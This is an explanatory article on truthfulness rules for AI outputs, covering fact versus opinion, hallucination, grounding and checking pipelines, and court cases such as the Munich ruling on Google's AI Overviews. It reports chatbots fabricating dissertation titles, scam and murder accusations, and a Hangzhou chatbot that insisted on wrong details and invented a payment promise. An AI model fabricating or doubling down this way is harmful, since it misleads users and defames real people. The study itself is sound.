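# Truthfulness requirements for AI outputs: separating factual claims, opinions and fabrications, and checking them against sources

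## Facts, opinions and fabrications in an AI answer

A truthfulness requirement limits what an AI system may assert. Laws, purchasing contracts and developers' own guidelines increasingly contain such requirements. The systems are mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The usual requirement is that a model state facts truthfully, mark opinion as opinion and invent nothing. Checking an answer means splitting it into statements, identifying those that evidence could test, finding the evidence and comparing the statements with it. Each step has its own research literature, and researchers in different areas often use the same word for different things.

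A model might give this answer to a visitor who asks about a local landmark. The bridge, the engineer and the journal in it are all fictitious.

> The Harwick Bridge opened in 1932. It is the most beautiful bridge in the county. Its engineer, Anna Holt, described the design in a 1934 article in The Structural Review. The bridge will probably need replacing by 2040.

### Sorting the sentences

The four sentences contain six separate statements, because the third contains three. Fact-checking researchers call these *atomic claims*, short, self-contained statements that each give one piece of information from a longer answer.

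| Statement | Kind | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The Harwick Bridge opened in 1932. | Verifiable claim | Newspapers or council records of the time |
| The Harwick Bridge is the most beautiful bridge in the county. | Opinion | Nothing |
| Anna Holt was the engineer of the Harwick Bridge. | Verifiable claim | Drawings, contracts |
| Anna Holt published an article in The Structural Review in 1934. | Verifiable claim, possible fabrication | The journal's index |
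| That article described the design of the Harwick Bridge. | Verifiable claim, possible fabrication | The text of the article |
| The Harwick Bridge will probably need replacing by 2040. | Prediction | Nothing yet |

A *verifiable claim* is a statement that evidence could show to be true or false. It need not be true: "The Harwick Bridge opened in 1732" is just as verifiable. An *opinion* is a judgement of value, taste or interpretation that evidence alone cannot settle. (Courts have tests of their own for opinion.)

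Wording does not always show whether a sentence is a factual claim or an opinion. *AFaCTA* (Ni, Shi and colleagues, 2024), a study of how to pick checkable claims out of political speeches, discusses the sentence "MIT is one of the best universities in the world", which could express a feeling about MIT or report its standing. The study classes the sentence as verifiable because a fact-checker can consult university rankings and surveys. "The most beautiful bridge in the county" gives a fact-checker no similar evidence to consult, but "voted the most beautiful bridge in the county" would, because the vote can be checked.

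The prediction fits neither class well. *Towards Automated Factchecking* (2018), which presents a labelling scheme drawn up with the fact-checking organisation Full Fact, puts predictions in a separate category, as hypothetical claims about the future. The sentence about replacing the bridge will be easier to test in 2040, but because it says "probably", even a bridge in perfect condition in 2041 would not refute it. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, warn against treating "X is true" and "X is likely true" as the same claim. They treat the hedged version as a claim about a probability, which is testable only if it includes a figure, such as "70% likely". Today, a checker can examine the basis for the forecast, for instance whether any inspection report estimates the bridge's remaining life.

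### How a model produces the text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token based on the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. It learns to compute these probabilities in *pretraining*, by predicting the next token across an enormous collection of text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and give helpful answers. Unless they also connect it to a search tool, the model doesn't look anything up when it answers. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* explains that the model predicts plausible continuations and does not retrieve verified facts.

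Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that models learn spelling and grammar much more easily than birthdays and other one-off details, because spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur throughout the training text and the details do not. For a simplified setting, they prove that a pretrained model's error rate on such arbitrary facts should be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If a fifth of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, since these appear many times in the data.

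That is why fluent wording is no sign of truth. A model could learn the form of the sentence about Anna Holt from thousands of sentences about engineers and their articles, while the name, the year and the journal might come from a single document or from none. The sentence would be equally grammatical in every case. Later training reduces such errors but does not eliminate them, partly because the usual tests reward guessing over admitting ignorance. When Kalai and his co-authors asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none asked for context or said it did not know.

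### Fabrication is about origin

A *hallucination* is a statement that a model presents as fact although it is false or has no support. A *fabrication* is a hallucination that invents something, such as a source, a quotation, a person or a figure. The labels "verifiable claim" and "opinion" describe what kind of statement a sentence makes, which a careful reader can usually tell from the sentence, while "fabricated" describes where the statement came from. A sentence can therefore be both a verifiable claim and a fabrication. The claim about Holt's 1934 article is verifiable, and its wording is the same, whether a model drew it from a library catalogue or made it up.

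For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots in May 2025, without web search, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning". DeepSeek gave "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning" and placed it at Harvard in 2005, while Llama gave "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games" and placed it at MIT in 2007. The dissertation exists, but all three titles are wrong. Each sounds like the title of a computer science dissertation, so a reader who had never seen the real title could not tell from the style that these were invented.

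Asking a model the same question several times sometimes reveals a fabrication. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes a fabricated short answer as one the model gives without enough knowledge to support it, so the answer is arbitrary and may change from one attempt to the next. For example, when DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Kalai's birthday and told to reply only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

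Some guesses are right, though. A random guess at a birthday succeeds about once in 365 tries, but if most bridges of Harwick's type were built between 1928 and 1937, a model that has absorbed the pattern will guess the right year about one time in ten. Suppose "1932" was such a guess and the bridge did open in 1932. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey of the field, would still call the statement a hallucination because nothing in the training data supports it. Under the definition that Liu and colleagues propose, an answer hallucinates only if at least one of its claims is false, so the lucky guess passes. The wider definition fits a ban on invention better, since a model that guesses correctly once will guess wrong at other times. It is also harder to apply, because finding the opening in a 1932 newspaper confirms the claim but doesn't show how the model arrived at it.

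In practice, checkers look for fabrication indirectly, through what an answer cites. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a test of how often models hallucinate in long conversations, checks whether each cited reference exists and whether it contains what the model attributes to it. In one example, a model correctly cited the paper behind SimpleQA, a set of test questions, but said the questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper stresses that the answers should not change over time. The citation of Holt's article could fail in the same way. She might have written for The Structural Review in 1934 about a different bridge, and a check that stopped at the journal's index would miss the error.

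### A claim can match its source and be false

*Factuality* is a statement's agreement with the world, while *groundedness* is its support in a given source, whether or not that source is right. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) test whether a statement *s* is grounded in a source passage *P* by asking whether an ordinary listener would affirm the sentence "According to *P*, *s*".

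Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a claim that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. The source passage gives only his date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the month of release, November 1968, but a listener can do the subtraction, so the claim passes. A closely related idea is *entailment*, which means that anyone who accepts a text must also accept the claim. Neither idea requires judging whether the text is correct. They deliberately leave that out and propose that evaluators measure source quality separately.

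An AI answer can match a source and still be false. In 2020 Ben Black, who runs a community news site in Wales, published an April Fools' story that Guinness World Records had recognised the town of Cwmbran for having the most roundabouts per square kilometre. He labelled it a prank the same afternoon. Five years later, according to the BBC's *'Google AI presented my April Fools' story as real news'*, Google's AI summary described Cwmbran as reportedly having the world's highest concentration of roundabouts. Below the summary was a driving-school website's article that repeated the story. The word "reportedly" was accurate in a narrow sense, since people had reported the claim, but the claim was false.

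In *DREAM*, Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues (2026) reproduced this failure under controlled conditions. They wrote 15 pairs of claims, each with one correct claim and one plausible false claim, and gave every claim a citation that matched it. Then they replaced a growing share of the correct claims with the false ones. An existing score that compares claims with their cited pages stayed the same as the share of false claims rose from zero to 100%. A second score, based on independent searches for evidence, fell as that share rose. Fifteen pairs is a small set, but the first result follows from the score's design, because a method that consults only the cited page cannot detect that the page is wrong.

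*Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) notes the opposite mismatch, in which an answer is correct but its citations fail to support it. The bridge may have opened in 1932 even though the linked page never mentions the date. A true statement can even contradict its source. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street but, when asked where he lives, answers that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who studies summarisation would call that a hallucination because it departs from the passage, while someone who studies general question answering would call it correct. Liu and colleagues therefore want every test of hallucination to state which body of information counts as the truth and which source takes precedence when two conflict. A requirement that AI output be "accurate" leaves both points open unless its drafters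 specify them.

### Truthfulness and honesty

Factuality is a property of statements, whereas truthfulness and honesty are properties of speakers, who can have one without the other. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) defines a truthful system as one that states something only if it is true, and an honest system as one that states something only if it believes it. Honesty therefore guarantees truthfulness only if all of the system's beliefs are correct. For example, a system that mistakes a passing plane for a bird is honest but untruthful if it outputs "It's a bird", and tells the truth dishonestly if it outputs "It's a plane".

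Evans and colleagues recommend truthfulness as the standard for regulation because an evaluator can compare a statement with the world without first settling what it means for a program to believe something. They also see a loophole in requiring only honesty. If training rewards a false statement and also penalises dishonesty, a system can meet both demands by coming to believe the falsehood. They acknowledge that nobody knows the truth about everything, so they aim their standard at "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such.

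Other researchers think a model's beliefs can be measured well enough to be useful. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) treats a model as holding a belief when it answers consistently with that belief, both when asked directly and in related situations. It defines a lie as a statement that departs from the belief and is meant to make the listener accept it as true. Suppose a model dated the Harwick Bridge to 1934 whenever anyone asked plainly, but to 1932 when writing a brochure for the bridge's ninetieth anniversary in 2022. This method could expose the discrepancy without any evidence about the bridge. The method is much less useful when a model gives a different birthday at every attempt, because the model then has no stable belief for the statement to contradict.

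A model can meet both standards by declining to answer or saying it does not know, which researchers call *abstention*. *TruthfulQA* (2021), a set of questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions, counts "No comment" and "I don't know" as truthful answers, so a model that replied "No comment" to every question would score perfectly on truthfulness. The benchmark therefore also measures informativeness. Without a similar measure, a useless system can meet a truthfulness requirement.

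### The checking chain

A full check of the Harwick answer runs roughly as follows.

1. Sort the statements, setting aside opinions and predictions.
2. Split the rest into atomic claims.
3. Estimate how confident the model is in each claim.
4. Find evidence by *retrieval*, which means fetching documents, from the web or a collection, for a model to use or a checker to consult.
5. Pass each claim and its evidence to a *verifier*, a model or pipeline that judges whether the evidence supports the claim.
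6. Accept, flag or remove the claim according to its score.

Not every system includes all six steps. *JointCQ* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard pipeline as having four: splitting the answer into claims, writing a search query for each claim, retrieving evidence and verifying the claims.

The score in the last step is a *confidence score*, a number expressing how likely a claim is to be correct or supported. It can come from the model, the verifier or both. Its usefulness depends on *calibration*, which is how closely confidence matches accuracy. About 80% of the claims that score 80% should be right. The *threshold* is the score above which a system accepts a claim, shows it or leaves it unflagged. With a threshold of 90%, the system keeps an opening date that scores 95% and flags or removes an article that scores 60%.

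Two seemingly sound lines of reasoning can lead to different verdicts on the same sentence. Suppose a search finds no trace of Holt's article. Xu and colleagues label claims that the evidence can neither confirm nor refute as "unverifiable" and count them as free of hallucination when scoring their system, whereas Fan and colleagues treat a cited source that nobody can find as a clear case of hallucination.

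## What laws, buyers and developers require

Few rules require an AI system to state only the truth. Some rules forbid falsehoods that harm a particular person or company. Others require a provider to take reasonable care, keep personal data accurate or have its model acknowledge uncertainty.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it demands | How it treats opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| German personality rights | Anyone who makes or spreads a statement | No untrue factual claims that damage a reputation | Protected, but less so if it rests on untrue facts |
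| US defamation law | Anyone who publishes a statement | No damaging false claims made through negligence or worse | Protected unless it implies a false fact |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Organisations that process personal data | Accurate data, and reasonable steps to correct errors | No separate rule |
| US federal purchasing rule | Companies that sell language models to federal agencies | Truthful answers to factual questions, with uncertainty acknowledged | No built-in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them |
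| China's generative AI measures | Providers of services to the public in mainland China | Effective measures to improve accuracy | Political limits on all content |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's own rules | Their models | No lying, and honest signals of uncertainty | Balance on contested questions |

The first three rules could all apply if a chatbot wrote that a named bridge inspector had taken bribes, but they would not apply if it gave the wrong opening year for the Harwick Bridge, because that error damages nobody's reputation and concerns no living person.

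### What Google's overviews said about two publishers

On 28 May 2026 LG München I (2026), one of Munich's two regional courts, ordered Google to stop repeating a series of statements about a publishing house and its subsidiary (case 26 O 869/26). The statements appeared in AI Overviews, the summaries that Google generates and shows with its search links. When someone typed the name of the publisher's online shop, Google's autocomplete suggested adding "Betrugsmasche", the German for "scam". On 20 January 2026 a search for both terms produced an overview that began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. The overview also listed the features of the supposed scam and included advice on what to do about it. A search six days later produced a similar text.

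The system had apparently confused several companies. It linked the publishers to other firms and to "subscription traps", in which customers sign up for paid subscriptions without realising it. An affidavit stated that no such link existed, and Google offered no substantial evidence to the contrary. The first source under the overviews was a law firm's warning about a different business, and the warning did not mention the publishers.

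The publishers' lawyers complained on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and pointed them to an online form. They filled in the form, and three weeks later Google asked for more information.

### Why the court treated the text as Google's own

German law had long protected search engines from this kind of claim. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, held that a search engine operator does not have to act until it learns of an obvious violation. It reasoned that nobody could reasonably expect the operator to vet every page it lists, and that the internet would be unusable without search engines. Google argued that the same rule covered its overviews.

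LG München I disagreed because the overviews did more than list pages. They answered the query with their own wording and headings and, above all, contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The court attributed the text to Google because Google had introduced the system and alone controlled its algorithms. It also rejected the argument from necessity, since ordinary links already make the internet usable.

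The court also saw a gap in legal protection. The publishers could not sue the linked websites, because those websites had never made the claims. If Google had to remove only obvious violations, people harmed by a less obvious falsehood would have no one to sue.

The judges in the 2018 ruling had also reasoned that a search engine operator has no contact with the people who wrote the pages it lists and so cannot usually investigate their claims. The Munich court answered that Google could at least compare an overview with the pages behind it, without contacting anyone. This comparison tests groundedness, and it would have worked here because the sources did not mention the publishers. It would not have caught the Cwmbran roundabout story, where the source itself was wrong. The Munich judges considered whether the duty to check begins only after a complaint, but they did not need to decide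 because the publishers had complained twice. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's commentary, suggests that this duty to check after a complaint may matter more to search companies than whose text the overview is.

The order is an interim injunction and requires no proof of fault. It forbids repetition, with a fine of up to €250,000 per violation, and awards no damages.

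### Facts and opinions in the Munich judgment

The court treats a statement as a factual claim if evidence can show whether it is correct, a test similar to the definition of a verifiable claim. If a statement mixes fact and judgement inseparably and the judgement dominates, German courts treat the whole statement as opinion. The judges went through the contested statements one at a time.

| Statement about the publishers | Classified as | Result | Main reason |
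|---|---|---|---|
| They are known for scams or dubious practices | Opinion | Forbidden | It rested on an untrue link to other firms |
| They are connected to those firms | Fact | Forbidden | The affidavit contradicted it |
| They lure customers into subscription traps | Opinion | Forbidden | Nothing in the customer reviews supported it |
| One of them bills customers after phone calls that never took place | Fact | Forbidden | The cited article was about someone else |
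| They demand payment twice, change names, withhold paid content and ignore enquiries | Fact | Forbidden | Google could not show it was true |
| They work with a certain debt collector | Fact | Allowed | The publishers did not show it was false |
| They sell subscriptions and collect debts in a dubious way | Not in the overviews | Allowed | At most, readers might infer it |

Two of the forbidden statements are opinions. German constitutional law protects opinions even when they are groundless or exaggerated, so the court had to weigh Google's freedom of expression against the publishers' reputation. Google lost partly because the opinion that the publishers were known for dubious practices relied mainly on a connection that did not exist, and an opinion with a false factual basis deserves less protection. The judges also gave little weight to an opinion that an algorithm had generated and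 that expressed no person's conviction. On this reasoning, labelling such a sentence as opinion would not protect a developer.

The statement about subscription traps shows how far a legal classification can differ from a fact-checker's. Contracts and testimony could settle whether customers signed up without knowing it, but the court found that the statement was mainly a value judgement.

In the judgment, whether a statement counts as "untrue" also depends on which side has the burden of proof. The claim that the publishers do not answer their telephones could seriously damage a business, so Google had to show that it was true, and a few reviews by unknown customers were not enough. The court forbade the claim without establishing that the publishers do answer. The claim that they work with a debt collector is much less damaging, so the publishers had to show that it was false. They offered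 no evidence, and the court allowed the claim. A fact-checker might have marked both claims "unverifiable".

### Readers who do not check

At the hearing, Google argued that users know not to trust AI-generated text blindly and can follow the links. The court replied that a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if further research could refute it. German press law already takes account of readers who see only the front page when it protects the subjects of headlines, and the judges applied the same idea to overviews. The text was complete and carried no hint that it might be unreliable, so users had no reason to check it. The judges added that the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it if users had to check every link.

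In a statement to The Decoder for *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), Google repeated its argument that people can "dig deeper and verify".

A Canadian tribunal had rejected a similar defence in 2024, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. The airline's chatbot had told a bereaved passenger that he could claim a reduced fare after travelling, while another page of the same website gave the correct rule. The tribunal saw no reason why he should have known which part of the site to believe. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. A company can meet this duty of care even if its chatbot sometimes errs. Air Canada had also argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. California's 2025 law AB 316 bars defendants from making a similar argument, that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, although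 they can still dispute causation and whether the harm was foreseeable (DLA Piper, 2026).

### The appeal and the other German rulings

Google said in June 2026 that it would appeal, as Connor reported for the broadcaster Deutsche Welle, and the judgment was not yet final. Under German procedure, disputes over interim injunctions end at the higher regional courts, so this one can reach the Federal Court of Justice only if the publishers and Google also litigate in full proceedings.

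Other German courts have reached similar results. Forrester (2026), in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*, counts two that treat AI answers as the platform's own speech. Among rulings against companies that run their own AI systems, the Hamburg Regional Court's is the closest to Munich's. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, notes that in September 2025 the Hamburg court applied personality rights to a chatbot's fabrication. The chatbot was Grok, and the order bound its developer, xAI.

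A more senior court has ruled the same way in a case about a business that merely used a chatbot. On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against a cosmetic surgery clinic, attributing the answers of its website chatbot to the clinic under unfair-competition law. Eckert's *Liability for AI* (2026) reports that the chatbot had given the clinic's two managing directors specialist medical titles they did not hold. The court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, and the judgment was not final in June 2026, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). The Hamm case is therefore likely to reach the Federal Court of Justice before the Munich case could.

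Some claims against Google have failed. PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI Overview lawsuit* reports that the Frankfurt Regional Court dismissed the surgeons' application in September 2025 because the overview, read as a whole, was "ultimately not false". The court accepted that a false overview could be unlawful. LG Berlin II (2026), a Berlin regional court, rejected a perfume company's trademark claim four days after the Munich judgment. Google's AI texts had named cheaper imitations of the company's perfumes and linked to the sellers, which the court considered search information, not advertising by Google.

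Grünecker prefers the Berlin approach. The firm warns that if every generated answer counts as the provider's own statement, providers will have an incentive to suppress too much. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) finds the two rulings compatible, and the facts support that reading. The Berlin texts largely kept to the content of the search results and included a link for each statement, whereas the Munich overviews contained claims that appeared in no source. The legal questions also differed, since one case concerned trademark use and the other concerned damage to reputation.

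### Why OpenAI won in Georgia

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia state court reached the opposite result in May 2025. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by a gun-rights foundation. ChatGPT first replied that it could not open his link. When he tried again, it wrote that the foundation was accusing Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling its money. The real lawsuit had nothing to do with Walters. Riehl found this out within about an hour and a half and never published the claim.

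The judge dismissed the case on three grounds, each sufficient alone. First, no reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have taken the output as a statement of fact. ChatGPT had told him that it could not read the document, OpenAI's terms and on-screen notices warned that the system makes mistakes, and Riehl did not believe the summary. Second, Walters had no evidence that OpenAI had failed to take ordinary care. The judge rejected the idea that releasing a model known to make errors is negligent in itself, because that would amount to liability without fault. Third, Walters could not identify any harm he had suffered.

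Disclaimers therefore helped the developer in Georgia, and the Munich court remarked on their absence. A warning would not necessarily have saved Google, though. The Georgia warnings came during the same conversation and the only reader heeded them, whereas the overviews addressed anyone who searched for the shop. Walters also sought damages, for which American law requires fault, while the publishers sought an injunction. A lawsuit by Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, may soon test the Georgia reasoning with more typical readers. The company sued Google in 2025 over an AI Overview that said the state's attorney general was suing it, and alleges that customers cancelled contracts as a result.

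American law on opinion comes largely from *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990). A newspaper columnist had written that a school wrestling coach lied under oath at a hearing about a brawl, and the newspaper defended the column as opinion. The Supreme Court refused to create a general exemption for opinion. It asked whether a statement is provable as false and whether a reader could reasonably take it as stating actual facts about someone. Adding "in my opinion" makes no difference. "In my opinion John Jones is a liar" still implies that the speaker knows facts showing that Jones lied. A remark that a mayor shows abysmal ignorance by accepting the teachings of Marx implies no such facts, so the law protects it.

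Google's overview might have lost its protection as opinion under that test too, because it paired the phrase "known for dubious business practices" with an alleged link to other firms, which evidence could disprove. The publishers would still have had to prove fault.

### Accurate data about people

The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, comes closer to requiring accuracy in itself. Article 5 requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and organisations must take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. Nobody has to prove damage to a reputation. The law protects only natural persons, so LG München I could not apply it to two companies. The court also found that the parts of the EU's AI Act already in force only allowed the companies to complain to a market regulator.

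The Austrian privacy group noyb has used the accuracy rule against OpenAI twice. Its first complaint, filed in Austria in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date, only block it, which would also block other information about him. The Austrian regulator passed the case to its Irish counterpart, which was still handling it in March 2025.

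noyb filed the second complaint with the Norwegian regulator that month. Arve Hjalmar Holmen had asked ChatGPT who he was, and it said he had been convicted of murdering two of his children. The story was fabricated, but it correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. The answer no longer appeared after OpenAI connected ChatGPT to web search, but noyb argued that the false data might still be inside the model.

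The rule is therefore difficult to apply to language models. A company can correct a wrong birthday in a database by changing one entry. A model has no such entry and may give a different wrong date each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Adam Kalai's birthday. A task force of European data protection authorities concluded in May 2024 that warning users about ChatGPT's limited reliability is helpful but does not satisfy the accuracy principle. The task force's view of such warnings is closer to the Munich judges' than to the Georgia court's.

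### A buyer's rule and a provider's rule

The United States government requires truthfulness from the language models it buys. An executive order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, tells federal agencies to buy only models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

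The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal purchasing, issued guidance on 11 December 2025 on applying the order. New contracts for language models must make compliance a condition of eligibility and payment, and agencies should add such terms to existing contracts where practicable. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures. Vendors must supply an acceptable-use policy, model documentation, user guidance and a way to report outputs that break the principles. The guidance sets no maximum error rate, so in practice vendors show compliance mostly through documents. The order affects the wider public only if vendors sell everyone the same model they sell to the government.

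China softened its accuracy requirement between the draft and final rules. The draft, published by its internet regulator in April 2023, required generated content to be "true and accurate". No provider could have met that requirement with any existing language model, since all of them make errors. The final Interim Measures, in force since 15 August 2023, require providers to take effective measures to improve the accuracy and reliability of generated content. They still ban "false and harmful information" and require content to uphold "core socialist values".

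The Hangzhou Internet Court has since applied a standard of care to a chatbot provider. The chatbot gave a user wrong details about a university campus. When he objected, it repeated that the details were right and generated a promise to pay him 100,000 yuan if they were wrong. He sued the company. In a decision that became public in January 2026, the court held that the chatbot's promise did not bind the provider and that the provider was liable only if it was at fault. The claim failed because the company had warned users about errors and used recognised methods to improve accuracy.

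### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models to do

Developers also set rules for their own models. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, models should by default not mislead users, either by making false statements or by leaving out information that would change the user's understanding. Separate guidance on factual errors and uncertainty ranks possible answers from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. A model that follows this ranking should abstain when it is likely to be wrong, but most tests penalise abstaining, according to Kalai and colleagues.

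Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with. This rules out white lies and technically true statements chosen to give a false impression. Claude should also be open about how confident it is. These are mostly rules about honesty, in Evans and colleagues' sense, so a model that gave the wrong date for a bridge because it believed that date was correct would not break the rule against lying.

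OpenAI and Anthropic both exempt role play from their honesty rules. OpenAI's Model Spec permits it when the user has started it, explicitly or by implication. Anthropic's constitution applies its honesty rules only to *sincere* assertions, meaning statements a speaker puts forward as true. When a user asks for a persuasive essay or a villain's speech, both sides know that the words don't express Claude's own view. The constitution also lets Claude explain what a religious teaching means to believers without adding that it may be false. A verifier that checks sentences in isolation can't tell whether an assertion is sincere, so it would mark a novel's plot as a series of falsehoods.

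OpenAI asks its models to describe the significant views on contested questions fairly and to give more attention to those with better support. Anthropic says Claude should generally keep its opinions to itself where informed people disagree because of differing values or ambiguous evidence, as on the ethics of abortion. Where the evidence is clear, as on the shape of the earth, Claude should say so plainly, even if some people don't want to hear it.

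Users cannot enforce either document the way the Munich publishers enforced their rights. The documents describe what the companies train their models to do, and the models do not always do it.

### Two proposals for a wider duty

None of the laws above would require a chatbot to give an ordinary visitor the correct date for the Harwick Bridge, but two groups of researchers have proposed duties that might.

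Evans and colleagues would hold AI systems to a stricter standard than people. The law punishes human falsehoods only in limited settings such as fraud, perjury and defamation, partly because intent is hard to prove and policing everyday speech would be costly and oppressive. Those reasons are weaker for an AI system that talks to millions of people and whose developer can test it in advance. They want to target "negligent falsehoods", meaning avoidable errors, and a ban on these would require no proof of intent. They suggest one set of institutions to test systems before release and another to judge disputed statements afterwards.

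In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell use the term *careless speech* for confident, plausible answers that contain subtle errors, misleading references or one-sided information, or that leave out how uncertain the matter is. A single such answer may harm no one, but over time many of them could degrade science, education and public debate. They found that duties to tell the truth in EU law mostly bind particular sectors, professions or state bodies. They propose a legal duty for the providers of language models and want open, democratic processes to guide how models handle truth.

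The second proposal is broader, because a true answer that presents only one side of an ongoing dispute could count as careless speech. It is also harder to enforce, since a regulator would have to judge what an answer should have included.

American courts have been wary of making authors and publishers legally responsible for accuracy. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia to pick wild mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the publisher had no duty to investigate the book's accuracy, partly because the fear of liability could inhibit the sharing of ideas. The analogy to AI is imperfect because the publisher in *Winter* had not written the text, and because an AI company can run automatic checks on every answer, while a publisher would have to re-research each book by hand. But the concern about over-caution still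 applies, since a provider facing penalties for every error could have its model decline most questions.

### Who decides what is true?

A more basic objection is that a duty to tell the truth requires someone to decide what is true, and whoever decides gains power over what everyone else reads. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, and four justices warned that the American constitutional tradition rejects any equivalent of George Orwell's Ministry of Truth. *Truth Machines* (2023), by Luke Munn, Liam Magee and Vanicka Arora, makes a related criticism of AI developers, arguing that language models blend conflicting ideas of truth from their training data and human raters into confident statements that hide the conflict.

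Existing rules partly support the objection. The American order on truth-seeking singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts AI output, and China puts its accuracy duty in the same article as core socialist values. Evans and colleagues themselves warn that political interests could capture the bodies that judge truthfulness and use them for censorship and propaganda.

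The objection is much weaker against rulings on individual statements. Courts have always decided whether particular claims are true, using evidence and burdens of proof. The Munich judges reached their decision with an affidavit, a few customer reviews and a rule on the burden of proof, without having to find out whether the publishers worked with a debt collector. Their decision bound Google only on the contested statements, and a higher court can correct it.

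A general duty is more likely to lead to an official truth, because it covers millions of answers that nobody has complained about, and a regulator needs something to check them against. It can check the year a bridge opened against newspapers of the time, but economists disagree about the effects of a minimum wage, so an official answer would impose one side's view. Drafters can avoid naming an official truth with a narrower requirement, either that an answer's sources support it, as the Munich court expected of Google, or that the model acknowledge disagreement, as the American order does. However, an answer can meet the first requirement while repeating errors in its sources, and the second requires someone to decide which disputes are genuine.

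## Telling factual claims from opinions

Any rule that treats opinions more leniently than factual claims requires first deciding which sentences are which. The Munich judges could consider a few phrases one at a time, but an automatic checker has to sort every sentence of every answer. It therefore uses a *classifier*, a program that assigns each sentence to one of a fixed set of classes.

### What the labels mean

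Ni and colleagues, who developed the AFaCTA method for political speeches, treat an opinion as a judgement that someone draws from facts. Because a sentence often contains both, they define a *factual claim* as any statement that explicitly presents some verifiable fact, whatever else it contains. A governor who thanks "my wife of 34 years" has made a factual claim, because the number could be checked against records. "The pizza is delicious" counts as opinion because it assumes that pizza is food without stating it.

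Detail makes a statement verifiable. The annotators, who label example sentences, ask whether a fact-checker would know what to look up. "Birmingham is small" is too vague to check. "Birmingham is small compared to London" is better but leaves open whether to compare area or population, and adding "in population" settles that. Annotators can answer yes, no or maybe, and after a maybe they decide whether the sentence leans towards fact or opinion. The final labels have only two classes, so they don't distinguish close calls from clear cases.

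Some datasets label *subjectivity*, meaning whether a sentence expresses its author's viewpoint, instead of verifiability. The two labels often coincide, but a governor who is "proud to report" that the state has run projects in almost all of its 67 counties is both expressing a viewpoint and making a checkable claim. Verifiability is the more useful label for a truthfulness requirement because a subjective sentence can still contain a false factual claim.

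### Prompted models and trained classifiers

A developer can prompt a general language model to separate factual claims from opinions, or *fine-tune* a smaller one, which means training it further on sentences that people have labelled. Ni and colleagues tried both on American governors' annual speeches. Their test set has 816 sentences from 2022, of which 521 contain a factual claim.

AFaCTA prompts a model in three ways to decide whether a sentence is a factual claim. In the first, the model answers only yes or no to whether the sentence contains objective information. In the second, it separates the objective content from the subjective, extracts the factual part and reasons about whether anyone could verify it. In the third, it argues both sides and then judges the debate twice, with the arguments in opposite orders. The first two answers count as one vote each and the two judgements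 as half a vote each. A sentence counts as a factual claim if it gets more than 1.5 of the three votes.

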